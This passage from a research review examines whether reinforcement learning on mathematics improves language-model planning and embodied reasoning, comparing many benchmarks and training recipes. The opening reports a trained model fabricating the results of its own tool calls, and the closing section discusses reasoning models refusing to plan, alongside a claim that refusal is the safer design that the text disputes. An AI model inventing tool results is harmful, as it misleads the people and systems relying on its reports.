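One of Qwen's failures on ToolUse shows how this can happen. The task was to fetch five facts about axolotls. The original model issued one correct command and stopped. The trained model issued the same command, then invented the rest of the exchange and repeated the command, so the grader marked it wrong. Finishing the solution without stopping is usually right in mathematics, but an agent in a kitchen has to stop after each command and wait for the result. Making up that result harms a planner more than being weaker at mathematics does.

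Cheng and colleagues explain the opposite results with their theory of strategy selection. Before training, Qwen and Gemma are likely to use different strategies and represent the problems differently, so the same rewards can reinforce useful strategies in one model and suppress them in the other. A similar mismatch could explain why SFT harmed Gemma more, since the worked solutions came from a Qwen model and were probably closer to how the other Qwen model already solved problems. After SFT, Gemma's scores fell on all 14 tests outside mathematics, while Qwen's fell on ten and rose on four.

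A simpler possibility is that some of Qwen's gain came from getting better at answering questions in general, which Gemma did well from the start. Google had already trained Gemma to follow instructions and answer in the expected form (the "IT" in its name stands for instruction-tuned), and it started with a higher ACPBench score than Qwen reached after mathematics training. Gemma also had less improvement in mathematics to transfer. Its score on MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, rose only from 80.9% to 82.9%, while Qwen's rose from 75.5% to 87.4%.

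The experiments can't separate these explanations. The researchers examined which strategies Qwen used before and after training, but on 240 mathematics, science and programming questions, none from a planning benchmark. Training an instruction-tuned Qwen and a base version of Gemma on the same problems would be a more direct test.

### One attempt or a thousand at BoxNet

Cheng and colleagues looked more closely at what changed on BoxNet, where they had each model attempt each of 100 problems 1,024 times. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and Pass@1024 is the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts.

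| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 3.8% | 34.0% |
| Qwen, mathematics | 9.9% | 51.0% |
| Qwen, mathematics and code | 11.2% | 67.0% |
| Gemma, original | 9.1% | 16.0% |
| Gemma, mathematics | 7.3% | 30.0% |

After training on mathematics alone, Qwen became more than twice as likely to produce a correct plan at the first attempt, and it found at least one correct plan for 17 more problems. This is the clearest gain in writing whole plans from such training, though the trained model still failed about nine times out of ten.

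After training, Gemma could occasionally solve more kinds of layout, but it was less reliable on those it could already solve. Before training, all its correct plans came from 16 problems, which it solved in about 57% of attempts. Training lowered that rate to about 40%, a loss of 2,819 correct plans. The model also solved 14 new problems, but these added only 1,011 correct plans, 749 of them from a single problem. On the other 13, it succeeded in about 2% of attempts.

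The problem with 749 successes inspired the small example above. A blue box has to move to a neighbouring square before an arm can deliver it. The original Gemma never solved it. In one pair of answers the researchers compared, the original's plan delivered only the red box, while the trained model's plan included the intermediate move and delivered all three boxes. Both answers were in the required format, so in this case the improvement was in the plan itself. This is only one pair of answers, but practice at checking every condition of a problem might produce this kind of difference.

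Pass@1024 matters more when there is a way to identify a working plan among the attempts. For BoxNet, a program can check a thousand plans and keep one that works. A robot without an accurate simulator has to act on its first plan, and mathematics training raised the success rate of first plans for Qwen but lowered it for Gemma.

Reinforcement learning does not raise Pass@1024 on every task. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the same training raised Qwen's Pass@1 from 15.7% to 33.5% but lowered its Pass@1024 from 90.0% to 83.3%. The test has only 30 questions, so the drop amounts to two problems. In 1,024 attempts at each, the original model had solved one three times and the other once. Cheng and colleagues observe that large gains mostly occur where the base model seldom succeeds, as on BoxNet.

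### What adding code changed

The copy of Qwen trained on the mixed set did better on both planning tests than the copy trained on mathematics alone, even though programming problems made up less than a tenth of the mixed set. It scored 6 points higher on ACPBench and solved 16 more BoxNet problems at least once. This fits the idea that tracing code is good practice for planning.

The experiment doesn't establish that, however. The mixed copy was also much better at mathematics, scoring 46.2% on the 2024 AIME against 33.1%, so it may have learned more from its training whatever the subject. The experiment didn't include a copy trained on code alone, or one that received 5,000 extra mathematics problems instead. The mixed copy's one-attempt success on BoxNet rose by only 1.4 points, and its ToolUse score fell slightly.

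Adding code didn't even help with every programming problem. One problem asked for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a long list of numbers. The original Qwen solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and one of its correct programs was efficient because it sorted the list first. After training on mathematics and code, every program the model wrote ran out of time. Its average score on the benchmark containing this problem still rose by about 12 points, so a model can lose a useful method even when its average score improves.

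Longer training might have changed the results. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to the scores over the first 200 updates. Over those updates, each doubling of computing time went with a gain on ACPBench of about 3 points for the copy trained on mathematics and about 4 for the copy trained on the mixture. They then continued both runs to 350 updates. The mixed copy's ACPBench score began to level off, and the curves predicted planning and programming scores less reliably than mathematics scores. Extending either curve to the much longer training that commercial models receive would be unwise.

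### Games, mathematics and the direction of transfer

Another approach is to train copies of one model on different subjects and give them all the same test. Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *GlyphBench*, did this with Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. One copy trained on 100 games drawn as grids of text characters, including mazes with keys and doors, survival games and simple arcade games. At each turn, the model chose a named action and saw the result. Another copy trained on 100 hard mathematics problems, and a third on 100 programming problems.

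All the copies then answered the same 3,100 Reasoning Gym puzzles, which covered algebra, geometry, graphs, games and pattern problems. The original model scored 56.0%. Training on code raised this to 59.0%, on mathematics to 62.3% and on games to 63.5%. Training on mathematics therefore helped with a broad range of puzzles, about as much as training on games did. However, the test had no separate score for planning.

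The small lead for games is fragile. It appeared only when models could write up to about 32,000 tokens per answer. With limits of 2,000 or 8,000, the mathematics copy did better, and at 16,000 the difference was inconclusive. The training also differed in variety, because the games generated new situations while the mathematics and code copies practised fixed sets of problems. Each copy came from a single training run, so repeating the runs might have changed the order.

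Some of the improvement came with shorter answers. The original model reached the 32,000-token limit in 22.6% of its attempts, compared with 6.5% for the games copy. A model that finishes more often will score higher even if its reasoning is no better. Training on mathematics and code also reduced unfinished answers, so finishing more often doesn't by itself explain the ranking, but it makes the size of the reasoning gain uncertain for every copy.

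The same study tested transfer from games to mathematics. Training on games raised accuracy on Reasoning Gym's algebra puzzles from 71.0% to 79.2%, with a limit of 16,000 tokens. Accuracy on 183 competition problems did not detectably change (78.6% before, 78.4% after). The competition test allowed up to 65,500 tokens, so learning to finish sooner would have helped less there. This could explain the difference, but the competition problems are also harder and less like puzzles.

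Stojanovski and colleagues had earlier found a much larger effect with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training on games raised its algebra score from 23.8% to 45.6%, while training on algebra raised its games score only from 8.4% to 9.2%, which at first sight suggests that skills transfer mostly from games to algebra.

The 22-point gain is less convincing as evidence of transfer from games to algebra because a good part of it may come from presenting answers properly or working through problems more thoroughly. The reward included a bonus for presenting the answer correctly, and the researchers attribute the rapid early rise in reward partly to the model learning to do this. The model also learned little about games, so it can't have carried much skill at them into algebra. In a related experiment, training on several games raised accuracy on an unfamiliar one from zero to 3.3%.

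In that study, training on algorithmic puzzles, the category closest to programming, raised the algebra score by 29.1 points and the geometry score by 22.3. The most relevant results would be that model's scores on games and on "cognition", the category that contains BoxNet, but the published comparison omits them. Training on logic puzzles raised the cognition score from 11.6% to 24.9% and slightly lowered the games score. Logic is formal, but it is neither mathematics nor code in the sense used here.

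Two other studies support transfer from games, according to Creus Castanyer and colleagues. *Play to Generalize* (2025) reported that reinforcement learning on arcade games shown as images improved scores on visual mathematics and on questions from several academic subjects. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) trained models on Tetris or on Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and found gains on other games and on planning problems. Both suggest that practice at acting in a small artificial world can improve reasoning elsewhere, but neither shows that practice at mathematics improves the ability to act.

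### How far the results reach

There is fairly good evidence that reinforcement learning on mathematics improves planning in text for Qwen3-14B-Base. Its scores rose on two different kinds of test, and the gains remain if we set aside the doubtful starting score in the first study. The evidence doesn't extend to language models in general. Gemma, the only other model in the direct comparison, did worse on ACPBench and on its first attempt at BoxNet.

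The models were also small, with between 3 and 14 billion parameters, and their training was short. A larger model might gain more from training on mathematics, because it may know more about the world that better reasoning could put to use, or it might gain less, because it may already plan well. Most of these comparisons rest on one training run per recipe, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary between repeated runs.

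None of the planning tests required the model to look at anything, and the plans in BoxNet never met an unexpected obstacle. Even a modest change in setting can disrupt reasoning that works well in text. In Amazon's *Portable Reasoning*, a model solved school mathematics problems given as plain text, but its accuracy fell sharply when the same problems appeared on a web page where it had to read the question, click on a box and type the answer.

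Amazon then trained the model by reinforcement learning on mathematics inside the web page. After a few thousand questions, most of the gap had closed, and the model also did better on history, law and medicine in the same format. Amazon gives no figures for either effect. If its account is right, skill at mathematics in text did not carry over to a simple interface until the model was trained in one, and a kitchen differs from a written problem far more than a web page does.

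## Training with images and embodied tasks

A household robot gets most of its information from a camera, so mathematics training can help it with chores only if the gains carry over from written problems to images. One group has tested this transfer directly. Others have trained models on physical scenes, and their results show what that training adds, but not how much mathematics training had already contributed.

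### Mathematics in text, questions about pictures

In *X-Reasoner*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model that accepts images as well as text, on text alone. They trained the first by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and the second by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to questions in mathematics, programming and science. The third received the SFT and then the reinforcement learning.

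| Measure | Original | RL on mathematics | SFT | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic questions in text (MMLU-Pro) | 47.6% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 53.3% |
| Academic questions with images (MMMU-Pro) | 38.3% | 40.6% | 40.4% | 42.5% |
| Diagnosis from medical images (NEJM Image Challenge) | 41.8% | 44.4% | 45.0% | 45.7% |
| Average length of answer, in words | 122 | 232 | 946 | 977 |

The second column of scores shows the effect of mathematics alone. The gain was nearly as large on questions with images (2.3 points) as on questions in text (2.7 points). It is small, about 40 more correct answers out of 1,730 on MMMU-Pro. The SFT copy did about as well but produced four times as much text, which would matter for a robot that has to wait for its next instruction.

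A model can often answer an image question without the image, by guessing from the wording. To check for this, the researchers hid the images, removed the questions that the models could still answer consistently, and compared the original model with the third copy, the full X-Reasoner, on the rest. X-Reasoner still led, with 36.4% against 33.4% on MMMU-Pro, but by less than on the full set of questions. If the researchers scored both comparisons in the same way, about 40% of X-Reasoner's improvement on MMMU-Pro came from questions that didn't require the image. On MMMU, an easier version of the test, the share was about 60%.

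The remaining improvement is real transfer from text to images, which corresponds to the photograph in the dishwasher example. However, the tests are mostly multiple-choice exam questions, and none requires a plan. The improvement could also come entirely from better reasoning about what the model saw, not from better perception.

### Longer reasoning and weaker attention to the image

Training a model to reason may even make its perception worse. In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. Across five perception tests, the reasoning models gave more answers that contradicted the picture, an error called visual hallucination. One model counted four people as three. Another reasoned at length about a shoe and wrongly concluded that it was already tied.

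The researchers looked for a cause in the models' attention, the weights with which a network draws on each part of its input when it produces the next token. The reasoning model they examined gave less weight to the image and more to the written instruction, especially in its deeper layers. They then varied the length of the reasoning artificially. At each layer they averaged the internal activations over long answers and over short ones, took the difference $d$, and added a multiple of it to the activations $S$ while the model was answering:

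$$S_{\text{steered}} = S + \alpha d, \qquad -0.15 \le \alpha \le 0.15$$

A positive $\alpha$ lengthens the reasoning. In the longer answers, the weight on the image fell further, and the model gave the wrong answer to a question about a grey wall that it had answered correctly at normal length.

Less reasoning isn't always better, though. On both perception and reasoning tests, accuracy generally rose with length and then fell, and models also did worse when the researchers left the reasoning empty. The best length differed by task, with mathematics problems that included pictures benefiting from long reasoning and perception tests favouring short or moderate answers. A robot clearing a table needs both perception and reasoning, so no single amount of reasoning is likely to suit the whole task.

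Mathematics is not to blame for all of this. Many of the models had also trained on images. In a later comparison, two 7-billion-parameter models for which the paper lists only mathematical data scored 60.3% and 62.0% on perception, while a model whose training included 62,000 perception examples scored 63.3%. The two models of that size that had imitated worked examples before reinforcement learning scored lowest, at 55.7% and 59.2%. Imitation may therefore harm perception more than mathematics does, but these models differ in many ways, and Liu, Xu and colleagues call their findings about training data observational.

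Attention weights are also uncertain evidence of how much a model relies on an image, because it may extract the information it needs early and rarely attend to the image again. That would be enough for an exam question, where the image does not change. In a kitchen, every action changes the scene, so a model that has stopped attending to the camera input will plan from outdated information.

### The Cosmos-Reason1 recipe

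The alternative is to train on physical scenes directly. *Cosmos-Reason1* shows in detail how this works, and how much reinforcement learning adds to imitation.

NVIDIA's smaller model also started as Qwen2.5-VL-7B. NVIDIA first trained it with supervised fine-tuning on nearly four million examples. The examples for embodied reasoning came from recordings of robot arms in toy kitchens, robots doing everyday tasks, people working with head-mounted cameras, and cars in traffic. The researchers wanted the model to judge whether a task was finished, whether an action was possible, and what should happen next.

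To produce each training example, the researchers cut a recording into short clips, each showing one action or subtask, and a vision model described the clip in words. DeepSeek-R1, which can't process images, received this description with a question, such as which subtask should come next if the robot is packing groceries, and wrote out its reasoning. A program then removed phrases such as "according to the description", so that the text read as if its writer had watched the video. The new model learned to produce this reasoning from the video itself.

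The training data therefore already depends partly on formal training. R1, which learned to reason largely on mathematics and code, wrote much of the reasoning about kitchens and roads, and NVIDIA found it good enough to train on. This suggests that R1's reasoning is useful for physical questions once something else has described the scene in words. We can't tell from this how much R1's mathematics training contributed.

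The second stage was reinforcement learning on 30,304 multiple-choice questions. The model wrote nine answers to each, and a program rewarded answers that chose the right option and answers that used the required format. The multiple-choice format makes it possible to train on physical scenes with the method that works for mathematics. But people had to check each embodied question for ambiguity and choose plausible wrong options, so each of the five embodied sources supplied only 200 to 252 questions. Programs could generate questions about shuffled pieces of an image, reversed videos and objects that vanish behind others, so there were about 24,000 of these. Because training drew on every source equally, the model must have seen each embodied question roughly 30 times.

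| Test | Original | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical common sense | 47.4% | 54.3% | 56.2% |
| Robot arm in toy kitchens: next action | 38.0% | 58.8% | 73.5% |
| Robot tasks: finished or possible? | 82.5% | 83.8% | 86.8% |
| Everyday robot tasks: next subtask | 40.4% | 49.4% | 54.2% |
| Head-camera video: next subtask | 50.0% | 63.0% | 60.0% |
| Driving | 36.0% | 55.6% | 67.0% |
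| RoboFail | 57.6% | 60.0% | 62.0% |

Reinforcement learning raised the average of these seven scores from 60.7% to 65.7%. SFT had already added about 10 points, or roughly two-thirds of the total improvement. Most of the gain from reinforcement learning came from the toy kitchens and the driving videos, while the score on head-camera video fell slightly.

The RoboFail row is the most informative because its recordings come from a collection that the model did not train on. Its 100 questions depend on small visual details or on a physical obstacle to an action. The whole recipe raised the score by 4.4 points, and reinforcement learning raised it by 2 points, or two questions. NVIDIA attributes the small gains mainly to a lack of similar training examples, and also mentions overthinking and missed visual details. The first explanation suggests that the model learned more about particular kinds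 of scene than about physical action in general.

The best evidence that physical training supplies something formal training may not comes from a separate test. Models judge whether a video is running backwards and whether an object has disappeared when it shouldn't have. Guessing would score 50% on either question. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024 known for its mathematics and programming, scored 51% and 49%. Cosmos-Reason1 scored 64.5% and 86% after both stages. o1's gains from formal training didn't help it with these questions. But o1 is an old model, and no one tested a version of it without the formal training.

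### Three other embodied recipes

*Robot-R1* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning without SFT first. The starting model was again Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, and the data came from a simulated robot arm performing five tasks, such as taking the lid off a saucepan. Given an image and the gripper's position, the model had to choose the next important position from four sets of coordinates. It also answered questions about where the gripper was and which way it should move. The reward combined a correct choice with the right format, as in Cosmos-Reason1.

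The researchers' own benchmark used GPT-4o to mark open answers from 0 to 3. In the best of three training runs, the trained model scored 0.76 for reasoning about movement, compared with 0.58 for the original model and 0.72 for GPT-4o. The average across the three runs was 0.65, below GPT-4o's score. The average for planning fell from 1.66 to 1.57, although GPT-4o's marks for planning agreed poorly with those of human experts. A gain in planning would have been surprising, because choosing the next position gives little practice at planning several steps ahead.

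The test least like the training tasks was EmbodiedBench's manipulation suite, in which the model issued arm commands in the same simulator but for different tasks, such as stacking objects. Success rose from 8.9% to 11.7%, or about six more tasks out of roughly 230. Two copies trained by SFT completed none. On a separate test of spatial judgement, the average improved considerably, but accuracy on left and right, which matters for controlling a robot arm, fell from 50.5% to 41.9%.

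Kim and colleagues also observed that the model's reasoning became shorter during training, whereas reinforcement learning on mathematics usually makes it longer. At first the model wrote broad plans, but later it reasoned more directly from the objects' positions to the required movement. This fits the theory that reinforcement learning selects whichever strategies are rewarded on the training problems. It also suggests that the long, self-checking style that succeeds in mathematics is not the best for choosing a gripper's next position.

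Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RoboGPT-R1*, trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct, to write whole household plans. SFT came first, on plans generated by Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the reinforcement stage, the reward compared the model's plan with a reference plan:

$$R = 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.8\,\frac{k}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps in the reference plan, and $k$ is the length of the longest sequence of steps that appears in both plans in the same order, ignoring any steps in between. Suppose the reference is to open the dishwasher, find a plate, pick it up and put it in the rack. A model that finds the plate, picks it up, opens the dishwasher and then puts the plate in gets 3/4, because three of its steps are in the right order. Matching the plans position by position would give it only 1/4, for the final step. Rewarding the longest shared sequence raised success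 on the main test from 42.0% to 55.3%, while position-by-position matching reached only 43.7%.

The plan in this example would earn three-quarters of the accuracy reward but fail, because a robot with one gripper can't open the dishwasher while holding the plate. The formula also doesn't penalize extra steps, since it divides by the length of the reference plan. The reward measures how closely a plan resembles a good one, and nobody executes the plan during training to see whether it works. Cosmos-Reason1 and Robot-R1 also score answers to their questions without testing them through action. All three apply the method used for mathematics to physical subject matter without giving the model experience of acting.

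*EmbRACE-3K* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that experience. It contains more than 3,000 tasks in realistic simulated places, where each action changes what the model sees next. People carried out the tasks, and Gemini added a reason for each of about 26,000 steps. Gemini had the complete recording when it wrote them, so some reasons may depend on things the person could not yet see.

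In early trials, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL failed in similar ways. When told to find a red car, a model looked left and right, did not see one and continued straight ahead. When told to approach the second bin, it lost track of which bin was second as its own position changed. If a target briefly left the view, the model often forgot it.

Without further training, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL-7B each succeeded in fewer than 20% of tasks in each of three categories: exploration, changing spatial relations and goals with several stages. Lin and colleagues then trained the Qwen model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by reinforcement learning, after which it outperformed the other two. A copy trained only with SFT did well on familiar kinds of task but much worse on unfamiliar ones. They conclude that reinforcement learning matters for generalisation, as Liu, Chen and colleagues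 also argue.

### Small models against much larger ones

How small models trained on physical tasks compare with well-known large models depends heavily on the test. When the small models do better, physical training seems to supply what general training lacks.

| Trained model | Test | Original | Trained | A general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cosmos-Reason1*, 7B | The seven tests above, mostly from its training sources | 50.3% | 65.7% | o1: 55.3% |
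| *Cosmos-Reason1*, 7B | RoboFail alone | 57.6% | 62.0% | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 67.0% |
| *RoboGPT-R1*, 3B | EB-ALFRED, the household simulator it trained for | 1.3% | 55.3% | GPT-4o: 51.7% |
| *RoboGPT-R1*, 3B | EB-Habitat, a different household simulator | 14.7% | 22.0% | GPT-4o: 57.0% |
| *Robot-R1*, 7B | EmbodiedBench manipulation | 8.9% | 11.7% | Claude 3.5 Haiku: 13.6% |

RoboGPT-R1's results show the sharpest contrast. It beat GPT-4o in one simulated home, EB-ALFRED, but succeeded less than half as often as GPT-4o in another. Its first training set came from EB-ALFRED tasks, so some of its success there must reflect familiarity. In the other home, over two-thirds of its net gain came from the simplest category of instructions. It succeeded on only 10% of long tasks there, compared with 54% for GPT-4o, although long tasks were where reinforcement learning had helped it most in EB-ALFRED.

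These results set a lower standard for judging transfer from mathematics. If training in one simulated home carries over only weakly to another, weak transfer from algebra would not be a problem specific to algebra. Large general models appear to have broader abilities than a few thousand embodied examples provide, and they gained them without training for these particular simulators. Their developers disclose too little to determine how much of this breadth comes from formal training, images or model size.

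The general models in the table date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer general models may well have overtaken the small specialist models, even on the specialist models' own tests.

### The missing comparison

Separating the effects of formal and embodied training requires four copies of one model: the original, one with formal training, one with embodied training and one with both. If their scores on a physical task are $s_0$, $s_F$, $s_E$ and $s_{FE}$, transfer from formal training is $s_F - s_0$, and embodied training adds $s_{FE} - s_F$ to it. Papers on embodied training usually report $s_E - s_0$ instead. For example, a model might succeed at 20% of chores before embodied training and 50% after it. A copy given only mathematics training might have scored 20%, in which case nothing transferred, or 35%, in which case mathematics alone would have supplied half the gain. The published result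 would be the same in both cases. It shows that the original model had room to improve, even with whatever formal training it had already received, but it doesn't show how much that earlier training had helped.

The main experiments in *Cosmos-Reason1*, *Robot-R1* and *RoboGPT-R1* do not include a copy of the model trained only on mathematics or code, and *EmbRACE-3K* trains on its own embodied tasks. *RoboGPT-R1* is the most relevant, since an overview of its method lists mathematics among the data for the supervised fine-tuning stage. But its main ablations, which remove or replace one part of the training at a time, vary the training stages, the embodied data and the reward, not the mathematics data.

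Liu, Zhang and colleagues made most of this comparison in medicine. They used reinforcement learning to train one copy of their model on mathematics and another on medical questions, both in text.

| Test | Original | RL on mathematics | RL on medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions in text | 47.8% | 50.7% | 53.6% |
| Questions about medical images | 57.4% | 58.4% | 59.2% |

Medical training worked better on both tests, as one would expect. Training on mathematics alone produced half the gain from medical training on the written questions and slightly more than half on the images. The share could be much lower for housework, because a model may already have read the medical facts it needs, while a chore also depends on what the camera shows at each moment.

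An embodied version of the experiment would not be difficult to set up. X-Reasoner, Robot-R1, the smaller Cosmos-Reason1 and the model trained on EmbRACE-3K all started from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. Testing the copy trained only on mathematics on EmbodiedBench, with the same harness and reasoning budget as the original model, would measure the transfer directly.

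## Reasoning and non-reasoning models compared on planning benchmarks

Researchers usually have to test the largest models as their developers released them. They often give the same planning problems to a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and to a non-reasoning model, which mostly answers directly. Other studies vary the reasoning budget of a single model.

### What the two designs measure

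Comparing different models shows which one plans better, but not why, because they may also differ in size and data. Changing the budget of one model removes those differences, because the network stays the same. What remains is the value of writing more before answering, which is still not the effect of training on mathematics. Some invented scores on a planning test show the difference:

| | Short budget | Long budget |
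|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 35% |
| Same model after training on mathematics | 25% | 50% |

The trained model scores 25 points higher with the long reasoning budget than with the short one. The base model gains 15 points from the same change, so much of the benefit of longer reasoning was available without the training. Transfer from mathematics is the difference between the two models at the same budget, which is 5 points at the short budget and 15 at the long one. Comparing a released reasoning model with an ordinary one often amounts to comparing the trained model at the long budget with the base model at the short one. The resulting 30-point gap combines the effects of training and budget, and the models being compared may also differ in size or data.

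### Stacking blocks under meaningless names

The best-known planning test for language models comes from *PlanBench* (2022), which introduced a benchmark of the same name. In its Blocksworld problems, a hand must rearrange blocks on a table. The hand can hold one block at a time and can lift only a block with nothing on top of it. "Mystery Blocksworld" keeps these rules but replaces every meaningful word. Here is one problem in both versions:

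| | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Blue is on orange, and the hand is empty | Object b craves object c, and there is harmony |
| Goal | Orange is on blue | Object c craves object b |
| Step 1 | Unstack blue from orange | Feast b from c |
| Step 2 | Put down blue | Succumb b |
| Step 3 | Pick up orange | Attack c |
| Step 4 | Stack orange on blue | Overcome c from b |

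The Mystery instructions define each action by its conditions and effects. "Attack", for example, requires "province", "planet" and "harmony", which stand for a clear block, a block on the table and an empty hand. A planner that works only from the rules should do equally well on both versions, but a model that relies on having read about stacking blocks should do much worse on the Mystery version.

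Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, gave 600 problems of three to five blocks to OpenAI's first reasoning models within about a week of their release. These are the results when the prompt contained no worked example:

| Model | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 56.6% | 19.1% |
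| o1-preview (reasoning) | 97.8% | 52.8% |

The researchers guessed that o1 was most likely built on a modified GPT-4o. If so, those two models are the closest to a matched pair, and the gap between their scores is very large. Differences in model size can hide the benefit of reasoning training. The smaller reasoning model o1-mini scored below Llama 3.1 405B on ordinary Blocksworld, but far above it on the Mystery version, where familiarity with blocks doesn't help.

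These gains had limits. When the researchers replaced the words with random strings, o1-preview solved 37.3% of the problems. On 110 larger problems, each needing at least 20 steps, it solved 23.6% even with ordinary names. Given 100 problems with impossible goals, it correctly identified 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a follow-up by the same group, also found a drop in another domain, from 94% of problems solved with ordinary names to 52% with disguised ones.

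### Classical planners as a yardstick

The group also ran Fast Downward, a classical planner that reads a problem in PDDL and searches the states that permitted actions can reach, guided by estimates of how far each is from the goal. The names of the blocks do not affect its search. It solved all 600 problems in both versions, taking about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer. The o1-preview model took about 40 seconds per ordinary problem and cost $42 per 100 problems, compared with $0.65 for GPT-4o.

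Newer models have come much closer to classical planners. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp wrote 360 new problems in eight domains from a 2023 planning competition. Some are far larger than anything in PlanBench's standard set, with up to 477 blocks. Each language model had one attempt per problem and no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. Each classical planner had 30 minutes per problem.

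| Planner or model | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than any of the three planners, two of which had won tracks of that competition. Its lead depends on the mix of domains. It solved 44 of the 45 problems about making sandwiches for children with allergies, where Scorpion Maidu solved 23, but only 16 of those about coordinating planetary rovers, where Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The best of the three planners in each domain would together have solved at least 253 problems, eight more than Gemini. The planners needed only one processor core and typically finished within seconds.

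The results with random names are harder to attribute to memorization. Gemini's visible reasoning shows that it often recognized four of the eight domains from their structure, so it may have drawn on similar problems in its training data. But recognition can't explain most of its success, because with random names it solved seven fewer problems in those four domains and also seven fewer in the four it never recognized.

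Corrêa and colleagues attribute the large improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 mainly to training for reasoning. This is plausible, but the two models also differ in other ways, and OpenAI has not released versions that differ only in this training. DeepSeek-R1 would allow a closer comparison because its developer published both the training method and the base model, but the study did not test the base model.

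A high score on these benchmarks implies little about physical understanding, because a planner such as Scorpion Maidu can solve a problem about sandwiches without any information about the physical properties of bread. Success shows that a model can keep track of conditions and effects over long sequences, in one case for 1,729 steps.

### Two robots in a simulated house

Li, Hamilton and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models*, compared reasoning and non-reasoning models in a simulated home. They used PARTNR, a benchmark from Meta in which a humanoid robot and a four-legged one share a chore, such as moving a sushi mat from the kitchen counter to the living-room table. The model reads a list of rooms and furniture and chooses commands such as "explore", "navigate", "pick" and "place". Picking up an object works whenever the robot is close enough,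 so the model doesn't need vision or control of a gripper.

The experiments varied whether one model planned for both robots or each robot had its own, and whether the model knew where every object was or had to search. The table gives the share of chores completed.

| Model | One planner, objects known | One planner, objects hidden | Two planners, objects known | Two planners, objects hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
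| GPT-4o | 82% | 85% | 88% | 86% |
| Llama 3.0 70B | 84% | 84% | 84% | 82% |
| Llama 70B trained on R1's reasoning | 72% | 70% | 84% | 82% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 89% | 86% | 89% | 92% |

OpenAI's o3-mini came first in every condition, but its average lead over GPT-4o was under 4 points. Li and colleagues call the lead statistically significant without naming a test or reporting how many chores the models attempted. That number varied because each model ran for ten hours per condition. If each model had attempted 100 chores, the standard error of the difference between two scores would be almost 5 points, which is more than the average lead.

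The Llama model in the third row, which learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, completed fewer chores on average than Llama 3.0 without that training, so models that write out their reasoning should not all be treated as equivalent. Imitation damaged instruction-following in the training experiments with Qwen, and it may have done the same here, since PARTNR requires commands in an unusual syntax that many models got wrong. The two Llama models may not come from exactly the same version, so the loss may have other causes.

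Feedback is one likely reason that o3-mini's advantage is small. Models of every kind sometimes directed a robot to pick up an object in another room. The simulator returned a message that the robot wasn't close enough, and the model then sent the robot to the right place. A single invalid step makes a whole Blocksworld plan fail, but a model in PARTNR can often correct the mistake and continue. Careful planning in advance matters less when mistakes are easy to correct, as they are in this simulator but often aren't in a real kitchen.

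### Students directing a robot

*Navigating Task Complexity* (Dicke, 2026), a study at Delft University of Technology, comes closer to separating planning from the other things a model does. Its participants were 226 master's students in robotics and mechanical engineering who were new to directing robots through language models. Working alone or in small groups, they wrote instructions for a robot to visit three checkpoints on a 13-by-7 grid with obstacles. Software added a description of the map and sent each instruction to two Google models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and the reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A program then scored the planned routes on the grid.

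| | Flash-Lite | 2.5 Pro (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Successful plans, all instructions | 22.0% | 51.5% |
| Successful plans, student stated only the goal | 13.6% | 52.0% |
| Successful plans, student gave a detailed route | 38.1% | 46.9% |
| Plans with a collision | 61.0% | 31.7% |
| Refusals to plan | 4.1% | 5.1% |

The reasoning model led by 38 points when students left the route to the model, but by only 9 when they supplied at least three coordinates along the way. Both kinds of instruction require the model to read the map and produce valid commands, so most of the difference probably lies in planning, and this is the clearest sign of that in these studies. It is less clear whether reasoning produces the advantage, because 2.5 Pro was also Google's most capable model of that generation, while Flash-Lite is its light, inexpensive one.

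Dicke also concludes that reasoning models fail more safely, by refusing when they can't find a valid plan. The results on the task both models attempted provide little support for this. The two models refused at almost the same rate, and nearly a third of the reasoning model's plans still ran into an obstacle. The reasoning model was safer mainly because more of its routes were correct. Its refusal rate rose to 15.9% on the hardest task, which required reaching four checkpoints in a fixed order without visiting any square twice. Only the reasoning model attempted that task, and it succeeded 22.0% of the time.

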